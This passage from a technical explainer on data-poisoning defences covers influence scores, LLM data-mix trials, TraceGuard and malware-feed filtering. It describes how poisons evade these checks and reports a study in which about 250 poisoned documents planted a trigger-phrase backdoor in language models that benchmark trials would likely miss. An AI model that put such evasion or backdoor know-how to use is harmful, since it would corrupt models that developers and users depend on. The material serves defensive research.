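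If the model classified a flagged input correctly and nobody catches the false alarm, step 4 will delete honest data until the model misclassifies that input. The defender therefore needs to have someone confirm that the input is misclassified, or at least to limit the search to inputs already known to be misclassified.

### How attackers can manipulate the scores

An attacker who knows which score the defender uses can design poisons to evade it. For example, adding more poisons lowers the Shapley value of each one. In the earlier example, the 20 poisons share a total of 1, so each has a value of 0.05. If the attacker sends 200 and five are still enough for the attack to work, each has a value of 0.005. A defender who rejects points above 0.01 would catch all of the first batch and none of the second. The attacker doesn't need access to the model, only the ability to submit more data. The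 defender could still detect the larger batch by adding up the scores of all the points from each source, unless the attacker had spread it across many sources.

Copying can also make honest data look less valuable. Suppose a contributor supplies the only example of a rare disease, and it raises a model's performance by 1 unit, giving it a Shapley value of 1. If an attacker obtains the example and submits three copies, the four identical examples get 0.25 each. The attacker's copies have a total value of 0.75, although they add nothing, and a defender who keeps only points above 0.3 would discard the honest original. A leave-one-out test would give all four a score of zero, because any of them could replace the others.

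Gradient scores measured on a validation set can miss a targeted poison for the same reason that RONI does. For example, a model with two parameters might have a gradient of (1, 0) for the validation loss and (0, 1) for the loss on the target with the attacker's wrong label. A poison with the gradient (0.1, 1) then gets a TracIn score of 0.1 on the validation set, which makes it look slightly useful, and a score of 1 on the attacker's goal. Real networks have millions of parameters, so a poison can affect the target in many more directions without harming validation performance. The attacker needs a similar model and similar data to estimate the gradients, and must find a plausible input that produces the desired gradient.

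Gradients change during training, so a poison that looks harmless at one stage may look harmful at another. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that an attacker can simulate training and design poisons that have a particular gradient at the end. Such poisons could evade influence functions, which use only the finished model. Scores that trace the whole of training are harder to evade, since a poison has to push the model towards the attacker's goal at some point. The attacker also can't predict the exact course of training without knowing the random numbers that set the starting parameters and data order. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that their method remained effective against an attacker with partial knowledge who optimised the poisons to evade it.

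An attacker can also try to plant points that make FIT flag the wrong input. FIT may then delete large amounts of clean data to change the prediction for that input. Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest limiting how much FIT may remove before a person investigates. The limit can be a number of training points or a change in the loss on held-out data.

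## From 2023: Judging language-model training data by trial runs

Influence scores need a gradient for every training point, and a language model may train on billions of documents. Developers therefore run most of their tests on whole datasets, such as a collection of maths problems or a crawl of scientific papers. They train a model on part of a dataset, score it on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), and use the scores to decide how much of the dataset to include, if any. Developers built these trials to find data that make a model more capable, not to find poison, but the trials measure held-out performance, as RONI does, so any poison hidden in a dataset has to pass them.

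### Trials with small models

The Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its models' training data, describes its trials in *Olmo 3* (2025). To decide how much of each source to use, the developers trained many small models:

1. Choose random proportions for the sources and train a model with 30 million parameters on 3 billion tokens mixed in those proportions. Repeat this for about five times as many models as there are sources.
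2. Score every model on the benchmark tasks.
3. For each task, fit a regression that predicts the score from the proportions.
4. Find the proportions with the best average predicted score, without repeating any source more than about four to seven times.

With 24 sources, this takes about 120 models. Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so training all 120 takes about one four-thousandth of the computation needed to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 6 trillion tokens. The regression separates the sources' effects, much as the AME method does for single data points, so the developers don't train one model with each source and another without it.

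The procedure has no rejection threshold. A source that lowers the average score gets a small share, and a source can lower some scores if it raises others enough. In the developers' tests on models with 1 billion parameters, their chosen mix of web topics raised the average score but slightly lowered the scores on 13 of 54 tasks.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a similar use of small models at Meta. Meta trained several on each candidate data mix to predict how a large model trained on that mix would perform, then checked the most promising mix by training a larger model on it.

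### Trials in the last phase of training

Small models can't do some tasks at all, so a small model may show no benefit from a set of hard maths problems. Developers test such datasets on a larger model that has already done much of its training. They continue training it briefly on a mix that includes the new dataset while lowering the learning rate to zero, a step called annealing that normally happens at the end of training.

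Meta took a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, halfway through its training, and annealed it on 40 billion tokens, 30% from a new dataset and the rest from the usual mix. Meta describes this as a way to judge the value of small datasets but doesn't specify a score that a dataset has to reach.

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes shorter trials, called microanneals, on a fully pretrained model with 7 billion parameters. Each mixed a maths dataset with web text, usually in about equal amounts. The 19 microanneals used 130 billion tokens in total, fewer than three full annealing runs of 50 billion tokens each would use. The developers judged the results on a general knowledge benchmark and on 200 questions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

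The solutions in one dataset were written as computer code. After training on it, the model answered 50 of the 200 maths questions correctly, compared with 57 before. The developers then had another model rewrite the solutions in ordinary language, and training on the new version raised the score to 131. That rise is far too large to be due to chance, but the earlier fall of 7 questions could easily be. Developers can therefore use the trials to identify very useful data much more reliably than slightly harmful data.

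These trials compared the model with itself before annealing, so their results combined the effect of the new data with the effect of annealing itself. Annealing on just the ordinary pretraining mix raised the general knowledge score from 59.8 to 61.8. In most of the Olmo 3 trials, the developers annealed one copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of the new dataset and 5 billion of web text, and a control copy on 10 billion tokens of web text. They then tried promising datasets in a complete 100-billion-token mix, which also tested how the datasets worked together.

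The developers tried 25 maths sources in 80 microanneals and kept five. They also dropped four parts of Nemotron, a synthetic dataset, because those parts did worse than natural text. But a dataset could lower scores on some benchmarks and still be kept. The next table gives the results for a dataset of multiple-choice questions that a language model wrote from Reddit discussions.

| Benchmark | Web text only | With the Reddit questions |
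|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 55.6 | 58.8 |
| ARC (science questions) | 78.1 | 80.7 |
| GenQA (short written answers) | 53.4 | 52.5 |
| BasicSkills | 80.4 | 79.9 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 22.4 | 21.2 |
| Minerva (harder maths) | 6.1 | 4.5 |
| MultiPL-E MBPP (programming) | 9.6 | 11.2 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 16.0 | 14.5 |

Five of the eight scores fell, but the developers still gave the dataset 5.9% of the final mix because they wanted better multiple-choice answers. The 2010 version of RONI rejected an email if either of its two counts fell too far, regardless of the other. Here, a benefit in one area can make up for harm in another. An attacker could exploit this by hiding poison in a dataset that is useful overall, since the clean part would raise the scores by more than the poison lowered them.

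Results can also differ between the trial model and the final one. Meta annealed two Llama 3 models on the training questions of two maths benchmarks. The 8-billion-parameter model's scores rose by 24.0% and 6.4%, but the 405-billion-parameter model's scores hardly changed.

### Benchmark questions in the training data

A dataset can also do well in a trial because it contains the test questions. The Olmo 3 developers searched their data for passages that matched the benchmarks and found entire validation and test sets, mostly in datasets that other groups had published. They annealed one model on the original data and another on data without the matches. Removing the matches substantially lowered the scores on several benchmarks, including the reading tests DROP and SQuAD. But the original data also contained all of GSM8K, and the model trained without the matches scored higher on that benchmark.

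The effect resembles that of a contaminated validation set, although no attacker was involved. Most benchmarks are public, so a supplier who wants a dataset accepted can include material that closely resembles them. The Olmo 3 developers made their development decisions without using four of their benchmarks, which would help to reveal a data mix that had improved only on the tests they did use. They would also need to keep the questions in those four benchmarks out of the training data.

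### Selecting single examples

Developers can also use influence estimates to select individual examples. Xia and colleagues proposed LESS in 2024 for instruction tuning, the stage in which a model learns to follow requests. The developer supplies a few examples of a task, and LESS selects the training examples whose gradients are closest in direction to those of the task examples. GAS makes a similar comparison but uses it to find examples to remove.

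MATES, also from 2024, selects documents for pretraining. It trains the current model for one step on a single document and measures the change in loss on a reference task. After doing this for a sample of documents, it trains a small second model to predict the change for the rest. The one-step test is similar to RONI's comparison, and even more similar to the Zeno score that servers use in federated learning.

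Selecting only the best examples is stricter in one respect than rejecting harmful ones, because RONI admits a poison that doesn't change validation performance. If a selector keeps the best 5% of a pool and a poison scores no better than average, the poison has about a 5% chance of getting in. An attacker who needs 250 poisons in the training set would have to submit about 5,000. This advantage disappears if the attacker can make poisons that score well, because the selector will then select them over clean examples.

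*Characterizing and Defending Utility-Hijacking in Instruction-Tuning Data Selection* (2026) tests this case. It concludes that a supplier who adapts to a selector can exploit it, so a selector that is better at finding useful data isn't necessarily safer. Its proposed defence, CONCERT, combines the rankings of two selectors that tend to make different mistakes. It also checks whether the selector has taken more examples from one source than chance would explain.

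Suppose a source supplies 200 of 10,000 examples and the selector keeps 500. If the selector chose at random, about 10 of the 500 would come from that source, and the probability of 30 or more would be less than one in a million. CONCERT also corrects for the number of sources tested, since each extra test is another chance of a false alarm.

Such a test can't by itself distinguish a manipulated source from a good one, because a source with unusually good data will also be over-represented. And as with the provenance method, an attacker can get around the test by spreading the examples over many accounts.

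### What a trial would show of a backdoor

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities measured how much poisoned data a backdoor needs. They trained 72 models from scratch, three for each configuration. The models came in four sizes, and their training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. For the two smaller sizes, the researchers also varied the amount of clean data.

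The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. To test it, the researchers had each model continue 300 passages of ordinary text, with and without the trigger, and compared the continuations' perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250 or 500, and the models still wrote coherent text without the trigger. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

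They also ran benchmarks on a backdoored version of Pythia, an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers used about 5,000 poisoned texts to create a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. On eight benchmarks, the backdoored model scored 0.04 percentage points lower on average than the clean one. Four scores rose, three fell and one stayed the same. The largest fall was 1.0 point, on a logic benchmark called LogiQA. That is smaller than the 1.5-point difference between the researchers' own LogiQA result for the clean model and the published score.

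The study didn't include a trial of the kind that developers run, but a benchmark-based trial would almost certainly have accepted the poisoned data. This is because the benchmark questions don't contain the trigger, and the side effects were smaller than the ordinary variation in scores.

A trial might miss the backdoor even if the developer knew the trigger and tested for it. RONI's small training sets worked in 2010 because the damage from a dictionary attack depends on the poison's share of the data. The effect of these backdoors depends mainly on the number of poisoned documents, and a trial's sample of a large dataset may contain too few of them. The next table shows how many of the 250 poisoned documents a random sample of the largest model's training data would contain.

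| Trial | Tokens from the dataset | Poisoned documents expected |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, as for Olmo 3 | 3 billion | 3 |
| Annealing, as for Olmo 3 | 5 billion | 5 |
| Annealing, as for Llama 3 | 12 billion | 12 |
| Full training | 260 billion | 250 |

Each of the three trials would contain far fewer than the 100 documents that failed to create a backdoor. The trial model would probably not learn the backdoor, but the full model would. If all 250 documents were in a small dataset that the developer tested whole, the trial model might learn the backdoor, but the benchmarks still wouldn't show it. The numbers could differ for other behaviours or for a partly trained model.

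The largest training set in the study was 260 billion tokens. Olmo 3 trained on about 23 times as much, and whether the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays constant at that scale is untested. The researchers also found that their pretraining backdoors didn't survive later training on instructions. They note that others have found lasting backdoors in larger models, but those backdoors weren't inserted during pretraining.

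### Looking for poisons that work together

A filter that scores each document separately might miss an attack even if it examines the whole dataset, because each document may look harmless by itself. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *TraceGuard* about models that learn from pairs of images and texts. An attacker can make every pair look plausible, but the poisoned pairs must still push the model in the same direction to have an effect, so Li and colleagues look for patterns that many pairs share.

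TraceGuard uses existing models to turn every image and text into a list of numbers, then computes six scores for each image-text pair, including whether pairs with similar images also have similar texts and how often a phrase recurs across the dataset. It ranks the pairs by different combinations of these scores, looks for pairs near the top of several rankings, and uses the phrases they share to find more. It uses the pattern in the rankings to set how much data to remove, and it needs neither a validation set nor a trial run of the model.

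Li and colleagues tested it on 19 attacks against other filters:

| Filter | What it checks | Poisons removed | Clean pairs removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | Match between image and text | 36.5% | 4.6% |
| VDC | Contradictions between image and text | 46.9% | 23.0% |
| Detect-CLIP | Distance from similar pairs | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| TraceGuard | Patterns shared across pairs | 98.4% | 5.4% |

Results varied widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. CLIPScore, which rates each pair separately, removed more than 93% of the poisons in six of the attacks but none in two others. Detect-CLIP compares pairs with each other and found the fewest poisons, so comparing pairs is not enough by itself either. TraceGuard's success also depends on which scores it uses.

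Removing most of the poisons doesn't always stop the attack. In one case, TraceGuard removed 91% of them, but the attack's success rate stayed at about 94%. In a separate control, removing only the poisons TraceGuard had detected left the success rate at 79%, while removing every poison reduced it to 1.6%. The few that remained were enough for the attack to work, much as 250 documents were enough in the language-model study.

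TraceGuard can also miss small amounts of poison. For one attack, Li and colleagues tested four levels below 5% of the data, and TraceGuard missed the poisons at all four. Against another attack, its detection rate fell from 100% to 13% when the attacker knew how it worked and adapted the poisons. On data with no poison, it removed 5% to 10% of a single-source dataset and 20% of a multi-source one, so a developer who used it as a precaution would lose some good data even if no attack had happened.

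### Screening a malware feed

Security companies have less time for trials than language-model developers, because they keep retraining their detectors on new files. Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz (2026), in *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, cite an estimate of 560,000 new malware samples a day. They tested an attack that adds altered malware to the training data with the label "harmless". The table shows the detector's results without a filter. Recall is the share of malicious files it caught.

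| Poisons in training data | Share of training data | Recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 94.7% | 3.2% |
| Lightly altered malware | 2.9% | 86.0% | 0.9% |
| Heavily altered malware | 6.7% | 93.1% | 2.0% |

The lightly altered files did the most damage, although there were fewer of them. They mainly raised the score above which the detector calls a file malicious, from 0.60 to 0.79. The detector's ability to rank malicious files above harmless ones hardly changed, staying at 0.992 on the standard measure, where 1 is perfect. A validation test would therefore have detected the attack if it counted missed malware, which rose by about 87 per 1,000 malicious files, but not if it measured only ranking. Resetting the cut-off might also have repaired much of the damage.

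Dolejš and colleagues filtered the files with three classifiers trained on separate data. One uses the distribution of bytes in a file, another its text strings and libraries, and the third its structure. A file joins the training data only if all three agree on its label. The filter checks whether a file's label is clear, but it isn't a validation test, because it doesn't measure whether training on the file makes the detector worse. It is closer to the voting method that Cretu and colleagues used for network traffic than to RONI. It also requires no retraining for each file, which suits a feed of this size.

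The filter removed 95.6% of the heavily altered files and kept 84.5% of the clean data. Without a filter, though, these altered files had lowered recall by only 1.6 percentage points, so removing them could help only a little. Dolejš and colleagues report that the structural classifier also detects the more damaging kind of alteration well. But if 560,000 unpoisoned files arrived in a day, the filter would hold back about 87,000 of them, and analysts would have to check those by other means or leave them out of training. The classifiers disagree on these files, which may therefore include the new kinds of malware that matter most for training the detector.

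The experiments used a reduced set of 12,500 files and a single round of poisoning. In a real feed, an attacker could add a few files every day and see how the detector changed.

Companies also retrain the classifiers that screen requests to language models. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rapid Poison* that a small share of poisoned training data could make such a classifier block many harmless requests or miss many harmful ones.
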